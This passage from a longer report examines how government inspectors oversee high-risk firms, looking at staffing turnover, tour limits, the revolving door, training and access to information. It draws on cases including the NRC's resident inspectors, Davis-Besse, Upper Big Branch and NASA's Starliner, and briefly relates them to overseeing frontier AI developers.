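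Recruitment is still difficult. According to the NRC's *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*, permanent staffing of resident posts averaged 92.0 percent in 2023, but 16 sites fell below 90 percent. Seven of those were in Region IV, which runs from Mississippi to the west coast. Coverage at the region's Arkansas Nuclear One plant was only 68.5 percent. The NRC advertised the senior post there four times, twice with a 50 percent relocation incentive, and received almost no applications.

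Region IV put its turnover at almost 60 percent, a record. That figure counts every post that lost or gained an inspector, 15 out of 26, so it can't be compared directly with the 22.3 percent of 1997, which counts only departures. The region also had trouble with its supply of trainees. Of the ten people who left its development programme during 2023, only three became residents in the region.

The number of resident offices below 90 percent coverage has since fallen, to nine in 2024 (Aird, 2025, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024*) and seven in 2025 (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*). However, coverage doesn't measure how well inspectors know the plant. Since June 2023 the NRC has counted temporary inspectors towards the total after two weeks on site, down from six. An office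 could therefore score well with a succession of temporary inspectors, none of whom stayed long enough to learn what was normal there.

Turnover can slow a finding. The NRC aims to determine the seriousness of a potentially significant finding within 255 days, but in 2023 it missed that target at the V. C. Summer plant in South Carolina. Several people had temporarily filled the senior resident inspector's post, and what the NRC describes as unforeseen circumstances kept them from completing the necessary review. The problem was also hard to classify, so the staff changes were probably only part of the cause.

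### What turnover costs

The damage from turnover depends on how long each departure leaves a post without a qualified person. Suppose an agency has N posts, and a fraction t of them lose their inspector each year. It takes h years to hire a replacement, who then needs q years to qualify. Each year N × t posts become vacant, and each one lacks a qualified inspector for h + q years. At any moment, therefore, about N × t × (h + q) posts are either empty or held by a learner. The number of posts that a qualified person holds is about:

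N × (1 − t(h + q))

If an agency has 20 posts and needs six months to hire an inspector and a year to train one, then h = 0.5 and q = 1. With annual turnover of 25 percent, five inspectors leave each year, and each departure leaves a post without a qualified inspector for a year and a half. On average, 7.5 posts are uncovered and 12.5 are covered. With turnover of 10 percent, 17 are covered, so the agency has over a third more qualified inspectors for the same number of posts.

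The formula assumes that departures are spread evenly, that the agency starts recruiting only when somebody leaves, that recruits arrive unqualified and stay until they qualify, and that nobody covers the gap. If some of the people leaving are trainees who have not yet qualified, the agency loses a little less qualified time than the formula implies. The formula also counts trainees as contributing nothing, which understates their work, and counts a newly qualified inspector as equal to one with six years at the plant, which overstates the new inspector's contribution. It breaks down when t(h + q) approaches 1, because the agency would then have no qualified staff.

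Training time matters as much as turnover. The NRC expects a new inspector to qualify within two years, according to one of its vacancy notices. If qualifying takes the full two years (q = 2) and turnover is 25 percent, qualified inspectors would hold only 7.5 of the 20 posts.

An agency can avoid most of this loss by training people before it needs them. If a qualified replacement is always available, q drops out of the formula, and 25 percent turnover leaves 17.5 posts covered instead of 12.5. The agency then has to keep N × t × q people in training at all times, which in the example means paying five extra salaries. The trainees also have to take the posts when they qualify, and most of Region IV's trainees in 2023 did not. When a departure date is known, the agency can also have the new inspector arrive before the old one leaves. In its 2026 manual for fuel facilities, the NRC plans for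 about three months of overlap between outgoing and incoming residents.

The same formula gives a rough upper bound on the loss from rotation. If everyone stayed for the maximum of R years and then left the agency, turnover would be 1/R a year. The table uses the same 20 posts, with h = 0.5 and q = 1.

| Tour limit | Inspectors leaving each year | Posts with a qualified inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.7 | 10.0 |
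| 5 years | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 7 years | 2.9 | 15.7 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 17.0 |

The shortest limits reduce the number of qualified inspectors the most, and raising the limit from seven years to ten adds only 1.3. In practice the gain at the NRC is likely to be smaller, because a resident who moves to another plant is already qualified and has only the new site to learn, and an inspector who resigns after two years is unaffected by either limit. The new limit will help most if people were turning the job down because of the compulsory move.

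### What familiarity does to findings

Rotation is worth its drawbacks only if new inspectors are more vigilant than familiar ones. Two studies suggest that they are, although both examined inspectors who visit and then leave.

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah linked Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device factories in the United States to later recalls of the factories' products. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a factory, the risk of a later recall was about a fifth higher after the same investigator's second visit and more than half higher by the third. The most likely explanation is that returning investigators missed, or let pass, problems that a new investigator would have caught.

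The FDA does not assign investigators at random, so the result could have another explanation. A district office might send the same person back to a factory because the factory has a history of problems, and such a factory would have more recalls whoever inspected it. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. Recalls are still a better outcome to study than the number of findings, because they reflect what happened to the products after the inspector left.

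Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied private auditors in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). The auditors checked factories against codes of conduct on matters such as working hours and child labour, for the brands that bought the goods. Across nearly 17,000 audits, teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when they had less experience or training.

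Experience across many factories seems to help an auditor find problems, while repeated visits to one factory seem to make the auditor report fewer of them. An agency that moves its inspectors between firms keeps their broader experience and loses only their knowledge of one site. However, a returning auditor may also report fewer violations because the factory has fixed the old ones. The auditors in the study also had no government authority, and they reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, a pressure that a salaried public inspector does not face in the same form.

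It is less clear how either result applies to a resident. An investigator who returns after two years remembers the managers but has missed what happened in between. A resident has been there throughout and knows far more, which may offset some of the complacency. No comparable study seems to have followed resident inspectors from their first year to their seventh. The NRC is well placed to do one because it has decades of records on tours and findings.

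Banking provides the cleanest comparison of different overseers at the same firm. State and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a timetable fixed in advance, so a bank's condition does not determine which agency examines it. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examination. More banks failed where state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones.

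This study is about agencies, so it can't show what happens when one examiner replaces another from the same office. Agarwal and colleagues found that state regulators gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks. A state agency can apparently go easy on local banks out of concern for local borrowers and employers, without anyone seeking personal gain, so replacing one examiner with a colleague who shares that concern would change little.

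### Longer stays and fewer visitors since 2025

At the NRC, residents are staying longer while fewer outsiders inspect their plants. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed the large reduction in inspections that Nilsen had described, cutting direct inspection hours by 38 percent. A typical two-reactor site had been receiving about 2,000 hours a year, so a cut of that size would leave about 1,250. The commissioners approved the changes in March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

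The residents will take over a small part of the regional office specialists' work. A team will inspect the plant's engineering every three years instead of annually. The team that examines whether the plant finds and fixes its own problems will lose two members and also come every three years. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July, inspectors should normally examine only the minimum number of items each procedure requires.

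The NRC's case for the cuts is that the plants have become safer. King reports that events that could have led to an accident have fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and that emergency reactor shutdowns have been roughly half as frequent since 2020 as in the early 2000s. These improvements are large enough to justify asking whether every old inspection is still worthwhile, but they don't show how much the inspections contributed.

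Visiting specialists also see the plant without the resident's habits or friendships and may question something he stopped noticing years ago, a benefit that inspection hours don't measure. This outside view is more valuable the longer a resident stays, so there was a case for strengthening outside visits when the limit on tours rose to ten years. The commissioners have asked for a review of the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes, and the staff may restore inspections if safety declines significantly. But serious accidents are so rare that a gradual loss of vigilance could go on for years before it appeared in the safety data.

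The NRC also weakened the tour limit in 2024, when it revised its inspection manual to let senior managers approve several tours at the same plant, even back to back. Another chapter still set the maximum tour at seven years, but that limit would have little effect if managers often approved repeat tours. NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported the revision after investigating a complaint about an inspector who served as resident at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its owner, and then became resident at the same owner's plant next door, which the office found did not breach policy.

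### Leaving for the firm

Former inspectors often work for the industries they oversaw, a pattern known as the revolving door. The prospect of such a job may make inspectors lenient. It could also make ambitious inspectors tougher, if they believe that firms hire people who understand the rules and can find faults, and that a tough inspection is the best way to show those skills.

Legislators worry that the prospect of a job at a bank may influence the examiners who supervise it, and a case at Riggs Bank in Washington shows why. The OCC's lead examiner at Riggs went to work for the bank in 2002, after supervising it for several years. In 2004 a Senate subcommittee reported that the OCC had repeatedly found weak controls against money laundering at Riggs during those years but had taken no formal action. The case doesn't establish that the prospect of a job affected the examiner's decisions,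 but the bank's customers and rivals could hardly be confident that it hadn't.

The clearest statistical evidence of leniency comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners also granted more patents to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. That timing is hard to explain if examiners were simply joining the firms with the best applications.

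By contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, followed about 300 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and found that those who later joined law firms defending companies against the commission had generally obtained tougher results while in government. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, traced bank regulators' careers through their published CVs. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense, which fits the idea that banks were hiring them for their expertise. These figures are for whole groups, so they can't rule out favours by individual examiners.

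These results may be compatible. A lawyer's performance in court is public, so many law firms can admire it, and the companies he sues are usually not the ones offering him a job. A patent examiner deals directly with possible employers, who know best how generous he has been. Embedded inspectors are closer to the patent examiner because they work with one firm for years. In banking, most of what they find is also confidential, so a tough examiner can't easily impress any employer except the bank he was tough on. Leniency is therefore the greater risk for an embedded team, though this argument rests on an analogy and nobody has tested it directly.

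### Rotation, waiting periods and second opinions

After the Riggs case, Congress imposed a cooling-off period on bank examiners. Anyone who was a bank's lead examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in government must wait a year after leaving before working for that bank. The Federal Reserve later extended the rule to more of its senior supervisors. The delay makes it harder for a bank to reward a lenient examiner immediately, but it does nothing about examiners who have come to share the bank's outlook. It also makes the government job a little less attractive to people who might later want to leave, and a longer ban would deter more applicants as well as more favours.

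The GAO has examined how well bank supervisors use these safeguards. In a 2017 report on the Federal Reserve, it concluded that the Fed had policies to protect its examiners' independence but needed to apply them better. In 2019 it reviewed the OCC and found weaknesses in how the agency documented supervisory decisions and managed conflicts of interest. Documentation matters alongside rotation because it lets someone else notice when a serious concern in an examiner's draft became a mild one in the letter to the bank. The GAO judged the agencies against good practice and did not measure whether banks with better-protected examiners were any safer.

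The NRC relies on several checks besides the tour limit. Its *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a manager watches each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and records a judgement of the inspector's objectivity. The manager also asks plant staff about their dealings with the NRC. These conversations may expose a needlessly hostile inspector, but plant staff have little reason to complain about one who is too friendly.

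Residents must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. In 2023, all but two of the 116 residents did so. In 2025 the NRC missed its target, which Aird attributes to the government shutdown that autumn. A week is a small commitment and gives a resident something to compare the home plant with, but it is only 2 percent of the year. The NRC publishes how many residents went, but it doesn't measure what they noticed when they came back.

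Cross-firm reviews serve the same purpose on a larger scale. Examiners look at one subject, such as how banks value a type of loan, at several firms at once. A dedicated supervisory team that has come to regard its own bank's method as normal then has to explain why other banks do it differently. The team also keeps its knowledge of its bank, much of which is lost under rotation. But if an entire industry shares a bad habit, the comparison will make it look acceptable.

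The alternating bank examinations suggest that a second opinion is most useful when it comes from people with different superiors and loyalties. This favors letting an outside group re-examine some of a resident team's work, with the right to record its own findings, over relying on a shorter tour limit. An agency that does rotate its inspectors can stagger the moves. If two residents serve seven-year tours that begin three or four years apart, the plant always has one inspector who has been there for at least three years, as long as neither resigns.

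## Training: learning to recognise what matters

Even inspectors who have stayed at an agency for years can miss a failing part if they don't know the early signs. Training mainly strengthens the "recognise" link. It may also affect what inspectors write down, since the better-trained factory auditors in Short and colleagues' study reported more violations.

### How a nuclear inspector qualifies

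The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) sets out what new inspectors must do in their two years of training. Candidates usually work through a series of "qualification journals", which list courses, private study and supervised work at plants. The NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025) covers how the agency works, how to handle workers' allegations and how to stay objective. Once a supervisor certifies that a candidate has finished this stage, the candidate can carry out small parts of an inspection under close supervision.

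Candidates next learn general inspection skills, and then a speciality. Those specialising in reactor operations study the operating limits in a plant's licence, how to decide whether a degraded component can still do its job, and how plants examine their pipes and welds, according to the NRC's *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023). At the end, each candidate goes before a board of managers and inspectors. If the board is satisfied, the regional administrator grants full qualification, and the inspector can work independently.

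Resident inspectors now have a separate route with more practical tests. After a preparatory phase, they learn the basic duties at a plant under direct supervision. Their branch chief, or a stand-in, then watches them on site and judges whether they can work out the plant's condition, spot issues that need following up, and deal with plant staff at every level. Those who pass become apprentices. They do a resident's everyday work alone while the senior resident teaches them the harder parts. For the final test, they perform selected tasks under pressure in a simulated setting, in front of at least three current or former qualified residents.

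An oral board can establish that a candidate knows the rules, but a simulation can also test whether the candidate notices something nobody has pointed out, which is closer to an inspector's job. The manual describing this route took effect in June 2025, so it is probably too early to tell whether the route produces better inspectors.

Qualified inspectors take refresher courses, partly on important tasks that are difficult and rarely come up. An operations inspector who moves to another plant has up to two years to complete the required training on its manufacturer's design. Under the NRC's rules on refresher training, a new course is usually required only for people who qualify after it is added, although the agency encourages others to consider taking it. New inspectors may therefore learn the lessons of an accident before experienced ones do.

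### What the Department of Energy measures

The Department of Energy's facility representatives, who check contractors' work at its nuclear sites, also qualify in stages. Candidates first show that they have the technical competencies that all facility representatives need, which the department's *DOE-STD-1151-2019* (2019) lists for defence nuclear facilities. They then learn the systems and hazards of the facility they will watch. An interim qualification lets them do part of the job before they fully qualify, which normally requires a written test, a walk-through of the facility and an oral examination.

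According to the Department of Energy's *Facility Representative Program Performance Indicators Quarterly Report*, 80 percent of representatives had fully qualified in the third quarter of 2008. Representatives spent 45 percent of their time in the field that quarter, against a goal of more than 40 percent.

These percentages leave out empty posts, so they can make an understaffed team look better than it is. The Department of Energy's *Facility Representative Program Performance Indicators (4QCY2008)* records that 72 percent of representatives at the department's clean-up sites were fully qualified at the end of that year. But the sites had only 94 of the 108 representatives they needed, so they had about 68 qualified people, or 63 percent of the number needed. The Savannah River site in South Carolina had 24 of the 32 representatives it needed, and two-thirds of those 24 were qualified,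 so it had half the qualified people it needed.

None of these figures measures whether a representative would recognise a problem. The Department of Energy's *Facility Representatives Performance Indicators* acknowledges that effectiveness is hard to measure, and it deliberately leaves out measures of the contractor's performance. This is sensible, because otherwise a representative at a well-run site would look effective without doing anything. But time in the field shows only how often someone had a chance to see a problem. The resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio did well enough by that standard. During the refuelling shutdowns of 1998 and 2000, they entered the reactor's containment building seven times each, more often than residents at two of the three plants that the NRC later used for comparison.

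### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

The reactor at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel under an 80-ton steel cap called the vessel head, which is more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles carry the control rods through the head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, the escaping water normally flashes into steam and leaves dry, fairly harmless crystals behind. But if the leak stays wet, the acid can eat through as much as four inches of steel a year.

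In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side, which should have been impossible because the reactor vessel head around it was six inches of steel. They found a cavity the size of a pineapple next to the nozzle. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water there, and that it had bulged and begun to crack. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its backup systems to prevent a meltdown. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the head could have lasted another two to 13 months.

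The acid had been eating into the head for at least four years, and there were plenty of signs.

| Sign | Normal level | What happened | What people assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leakage from an unknown source | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8 in 1998–99, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair | A faulty valve explained most of it, and the rest was below the legal limit of 1.0 |
| Boric acid on the air coolers | Cleaning seldom necessary | 28 cleanings from late 1998 to May 2001 | The valve, or leaking joints above the head |
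| Clogged filters in the radiation monitors | New filters once a month | New filters as often as daily, with rust in them from 1999 | Leaking joints, though nobody found where the rust came from |
| Boric acid on the vessel head | A clean head | About 15 gallons of red-brown deposits at the rim in 2000 | Leaking joints, and the company would clean it off |

By the spring of 2000 the residents knew most, and perhaps all, of what they needed to work out that the nozzles were leaking, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The senior resident learned of the deposits at the start of that year's shutdown but did not follow them up or tell his supervisor. He remembered white crystals, and trusted the company's corrosion programme because he had reviewed it favourably the year before. The company's report described the deposits as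 "red/brown" and included photographs. A company official told the GAO that he had shown these to one of the residents. The resident could not recall them, but said he would not have thought the condition significant.

### Training, staffing or attention

All the inspectors the task force interviewed said they had received no training in boric acid corrosion or the cracking of these nozzles, and the NRC's qualification programme did not cover either. An older inspection procedure had included advice to look for acid leaks and rust while walking through the plant, but the NRC left this advice out of the replacement. The NRC also had a procedure for checking plants' corrosion programmes, which inspectors used at only 15 reactors in ten years. The NRC cancelled it in September 2001, six months before the workers found the cavity.

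The plant was also short of inspectors. For about a year from November 1998 it had one resident inspector instead of two. In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours there, compared with an average of 2,558 at similar sites in the region. A senior engineering post at the regional office was vacant during both the 1998 and 2000 shutdowns. Both residents had arrived before they qualified, because the regional office preferred an unqualified inspector to a longer vacancy.

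Attention was also a problem. The NRC regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, and the NRC's regional managers were busy with troubled plants elsewhere. The branch chief responsible for Davis-Besse recorded the symptoms in his daily logbook for about three years but did not think the leakage serious enough for a special inspection. In 2001 a visiting team used a list of short summaries to choose which of the company's problem reports to examine. The summary of the report on the vessel head mentioned boric acid but left out its colour and quantity, and the team did not examine the report.

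Lack of training looks like the main reason the resident inspectors failed to act on the deposits in 2000, although more staff would have given them longer to look. The shortage of residents was worst in 1999, when the rust first appeared in the filters, and it probably helps to explain why nobody traced the source then. By the spring of 2000 the plant had two residents again, and neither acted, even though at least one of them knew about the deposits. A trained inspector who knew that red-brown deposits could mean corroding steel might have promptly called a specialist. The GAO also doubted that filling the vacancies would have been enough.

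But others besides the residents misjudged the danger. In 1993 the NRC had agreed with the industry that plants would find leaking nozzles long before the leaks seriously damaged a vessel head. Some of its staff knew of tests that showed rapid corrosion, but the results had not spread through the agency. A course written in the 1990s could easily have taught residents that dry crystals on the head were harmless. Training inspectors on a hazard works only if someone in the agency understands the hazard and makes sure the course is right.

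The NRC's headquarters staff made much the same mistake when they calculated the plant's risk. In late 2001, after another plant found badly cracked nozzles, the NRC drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but then accepted the company's offer to shut down in mid-February. The staff estimated the annual chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant at 1 in 50, and the chance that this would damage the reactor core at 1 in 370, implying an annual risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500. The GAO's consultants concluded that this figure was too low, mainly because the calculation ignored corrosion of the head.

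Avoiding some of the failures required no specialist knowledge. In 1999 the resident inspectors reported that the source of the rust was still unknown and that the company planned to search for it during the next shutdown. The NRC never checked whether the company had searched properly. It also relied on the company to clean the head. The company announced in a newsletter that the cleaning had succeeded, but a videotape showed large deposits still in place. An inspector could have discovered this by asking to see the tape. Courses can encourage inspectors to ask such questions, and the task force recommended training in a "questioning attitude", but busy inspectors also need supervisors who expect them to get answers.

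The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that the agency's managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations. Inspectors now learn about boric acid and nozzle cracking. The GAO thought that severe corrosion of another vessel head was unlikely any time soon, but that a different kind of incident could still occur. An agency could test how well inspectors recognise serious problems of any kind by giving them old problem reports, a few of which later turned out to be serious, and counting how many of those they pick out. This would measure recognition more directly than the share of staff who have qualified.

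### Upper Big Branch

Federal inspectors also missed hazards at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. In its internal review, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA, 2012), which inspects American mines, blamed the mine's operator and its parent company, Massey Energy, for violating basic safety standards. But MSHA's inspectors had missed accumulations of coal dust and flaws in the ventilation plan, and had not examined some parts of the mine, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB*. MSHA described its inspectors as "at times limited by their inexperience, inadequate direction, training, and supervision", as quoted in GBH's *Mine Safety Agency Reports Failures Before Deadly Explosion* (2012). It attributed these weaknesses partly to earlier budget cuts.

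The causes are harder to separate here than at Davis-Besse, because the reviewers blamed several shortages at once. They were also MSHA employees, though from outside the district, and an agency has an interest in blaming its budget. Still, mining engineers have known for about a century that coal dust explodes. MSHA had the knowledge, which the NRC partly lacked, but failed to get it to the people underground or to give them the time and support to use it.

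### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, takes training more seriously than almost any other government body. The Navy has run nuclear-powered ships since 1955 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. When the Department of Energy set out to strengthen its facility representatives in 1993, it planned to compare its standard with the Naval Reactors model (*Status Report on the Action Plan to Strengthen the Facility Representative Program*, 1993). NASA also studied the office in a joint project with the Navy, the Benchmarking Exchange (*NNBE Progress Report*, 2003).

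The office recruits strong engineering graduates and naval officers, and its director personally interviews officers who want to join the nuclear programme. Engineers at its headquarters take a six-month graduate-level course in reactor engineering and continue to learn from senior colleagues, many of whom have spent their careers there.

The leadership is unusually stable too. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, ran it for more than three decades. A 1982 presidential order gave his successors eight-year terms, and the admiral who took over in January 2024 was only the eighth director. Directors who stay that long have a reason to train recruits well, because they will still be in charge when those recruits are making important decisions.

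It is difficult to say how much of the safety record comes from training, because Naval Reactors controls crew training and also sets the technical standards, approves the reactor designs and oversees the shipyards. If one of its engineers recognises a problem, the director can have it fixed without persuading a reluctant company. The Navy is also free of the commercial pressure to sell electricity, although it does face pressure to send ships to sea. NASA's account doesn't settle the matter, because it only describes how the office works and a Naval Reactors official helped to prepare it.

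The NRC could have shut down Davis-Besse but didn't recognise how badly it needed to, which suggests that authority is not enough. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 suggests that Navy training is not enough either. The operators had served in the Navy's nuclear programme. They cut back the emergency cooling water because an instrument misled them into thinking the system was too full, a condition they had learned to avoid. They were operators, not inspectors, and they had also had civilian training, but their Navy background did not protect them from this mistake in a plant with different instruments and procedures.

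Naval Reactors also has the advantage that nearly all its reactors are of one basic type, so a lesson from one ship often applies to the rest of the fleet. The NRC's inspectors deal with several designs, run by many companies. Training people to oversee frontier AI developers is harder, because the developers change their models and methods every few months. Someone who knew what had changed inside the companies would need to rewrite the course frequently.

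## Access: what the team may see and whom it may talk to

Even well-trained inspectors will miss a fault if they see or hear no sign of it. What they can see and hear depends on which documents and live systems they may examine, which meetings they may attend, which employees they may question, and whether they may arrive unannounced.

### What each kind of access adds

Documents show what a firm knew and when, and a dated memo is hard to dispute later. But the firm writes them, so they can be wrong or incomplete. Davis-Besse's owner, for example, wrongly announced that it had cleaned the vessel head. MSHA's accident investigators found that the Upper Big Branch mine kept two sets of books. Managers recorded hazards in an internal production and maintenance log but left many of them out of the official examination books that inspectors read. An inspector who could demand only the official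 records might have learned very little, even from studying them carefully.

A live system, such as a reactor's control panel or a bank's risk database, lets inspectors see readings before anyone has summarised them. Inspectors can also use it to answer their own questions, including ones the firm never thought to ask. But it shows only what the firm measures, and inspectors need enough skill to interpret unusual readings.

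Inspectors can learn how a firm makes decisions by attending its meetings. The minutes may record that managers postponed a repair, but an inspector in the room also hears who objected and whether anyone answered the objection. But managers who expect an inspector to attend can settle the argument beforehand.

Employees know things nobody has written down, such as which alarms the night shift ignores and which repairs never last. They can also tell an inspector which documents to ask for, and that may be more useful than the right to read every document.

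Inspectors who arrive unannounced see the site as it normally is. American mining law forbids anyone to give advance notice of a federal inspection, but guards at the Upper Big Branch mine radioed ahead when inspectors arrived, so crews underground had time to prepare. A jury later convicted the mine's security chief of lying to investigators about the practice.

### How bank supervisors spend their time

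The 2015 version of the study by Eisenbach and colleagues describes in unusual detail how a dedicated supervisory team uses its access. In 2014, the New York Fed's teams for its largest firms averaged 13 people each, plus about nine specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity. The table shows how staff working on these firms divided their hours.

| Activity | Share of hours | What it involves |
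|---|---|---|
| Regular monitoring and all other work | 60% | Reading the firm's reports and meeting its managers, but also tasks unrelated to supervision |
| Reviews across several firms | 16% | Comparing, for example, how firms plan their capital |
| Formal examinations of one firm | 13% | Studying one topic in depth, with a written report at the end |
| Enhanced monitoring | 11% | Studying one topic less formally, often with special requests for data |

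Staff classified their own hours, and the first row includes work that isn't supervision, so regular monitoring took at most 60 percent of those hours.

The teams may request any report or data that the firm produces. They receive many internal reports, some daily, and can look into the firm's own reporting systems. They pay particular attention to reports written for directors and senior managers, because these show what the decision-makers knew. So much arrives that the teams mostly look for changes since the last report. This is sensible, but it probably makes a slow deterioration easy to miss, because each report differs little from the one before.

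The team meets people at every level. The head of the team meets the chief executive and the board, the financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, and the risk specialists meet the internal auditors. Some meetings have no agenda, and supervisors use them to ask about recent decisions, with questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question separately, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble.

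Nearly all of this material comes from the firm. The teams get some protection against false information by reading the reports that managers use to run the business, since managers who falsify those reports also mislead themselves. A stronger check is to test individual transactions against the firm's policies and the rules. The teams do this mainly in examinations and to a limited extent in enhanced monitoring.

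How much a test can find depends on the size of the sample and on who chooses it. If a fraction p of a bank's loan files contain a serious error, and supervisors pick n files at random from a large number, the chance that they pick at least one bad file is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of a bank's files contain errors, a random sample of 60 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. If the bank picks the files, the chance could be zero even if the sample is large. Letting the oversight team draw the sample can therefore be more useful than giving it a larger one.

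The teams don't share their annual plan with the firm, but they give it advance warning of a formal examination of a particular topic, in a letter that also asks for information. They often prefer enhanced monitoring because it is quicker to start. Eisenbach and colleagues describe these methods without judging how well they work, so their paper can't show whether a team would find more if it spent more time testing and less time reading.

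### Insight and oversight at NASA

NASA distinguishes two ways of supervising a contractor. With "insight", its staff watch the work, read the data and attend the reviews, but the contractor makes the decisions. With "oversight", in NASA's narrower sense, the contractor needs the government's approval before it can proceed. Insight needs fewer people and gives the contractor more freedom in how it works.

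NASA moved towards insight on the Space Shuttle in the 1990s. In 1996 it handed most of the work of preparing the shuttles to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, which then inspected much of its own work. NASA's own staff still had to carry out some inspections, known as government mandatory inspection points, but NASA cut these sharply, to about 8,500 per flight.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken open the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, criticised how NASA managed its inspection list, though it did not trace the accident to an inspection that NASA had dropped. The Board asked for a full review and a system for adding inspections as well as removing them. If an agency only removes inspections,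 its list may not cover hazards it learns about later.

According to the board, engineers knew during the flight that foam had hit the wing, and they tried three times to get images of the damage, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided. NASA had a way to look, but its managers chose not to use it, so a contract with better terms of access would have made no difference.

### What NASA knew about Starliner

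After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA went further and began buying flights instead of spacecraft. Under its Commercial Crew programme, companies own the vehicles that carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA certifies that the vehicles are safe. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion with Boeing, for its Starliner capsule, and $2.6 billion with SpaceX. These figures come from *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of an audit by NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog.

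Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. As it approached the station, five of its thrusters failed, and for a time it could not move forward to dock. Flight controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked safely. NASA brought it home empty that September. The two astronauts, who had left for a mission of eight to 14 days, returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

NASA published its investigators' report on 19 February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organisations worked and named three root causes, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. First, NASA had been too hands-off at the start to learn what it needed to know about the spacecraft. Second, Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside their qualified range. Third,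 the Commercial Crew programme wanted two successful companies so much that it accepted greater risk.

NASA's engineers had less than the usual insight into Starliner during its early development. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes the investigators' finding that "NASA teams were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases". When the engineers did submit comments, they could not insist that Boeing resolve them. The design from this period did not meet NASA's requirement that the propulsion system be able to bring the capsule out of orbit even after two failures. According to SpaceQ (2026), nobody identified this flaw until preparations for the crewed launch, years later.

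NASA's contract also gave it limited access to data from Boeing's flight simulator training, but NASA OIG found that the agency did not use this right before the 2024 flight, and so never fully analysed the failures in the simulator. The auditors also concluded that NASA had at first been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. Staff who trust a contractor have less reason to ask for its data. The simulator records might not have revealed the thruster problem, which arose in the hardware, but NASA could not know that without looking at them.

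NASA knew about the thruster problem. Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that heat could push the thrusters beyond their qualified limits, and thrusters failed on that flight and again on the second one in 2022. NASA accepted the risk anyway. Better access would have helped only a little, perhaps by giving engineers the more frequent thruster readings that the investigators recommended. The main failures came after the evidence was available, when people had to recognise how serious it was and decide what to do about it.

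NASA had expanded its access after the 2019 flight, which went wrong mainly because the capsule's clock was set incorrectly. The agency planned to place staff with Boeing's software team and audit more of the software. That was reasonable after a software error, but the next serious failures were in the propulsion system. A team that asks for more access only where something has just gone wrong will often be watching a different part from the one that fails next.

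Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, blamed a "limited-touch" approach for leaving the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify Starliner. He also said NASA had applied insight and oversight inconsistently, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Isaacman took over after the flight, so he was mostly criticising his predecessors' choices. Outsiders can't fully check the technical details because NASA blacked out many of them, partly at Boeing's direction.

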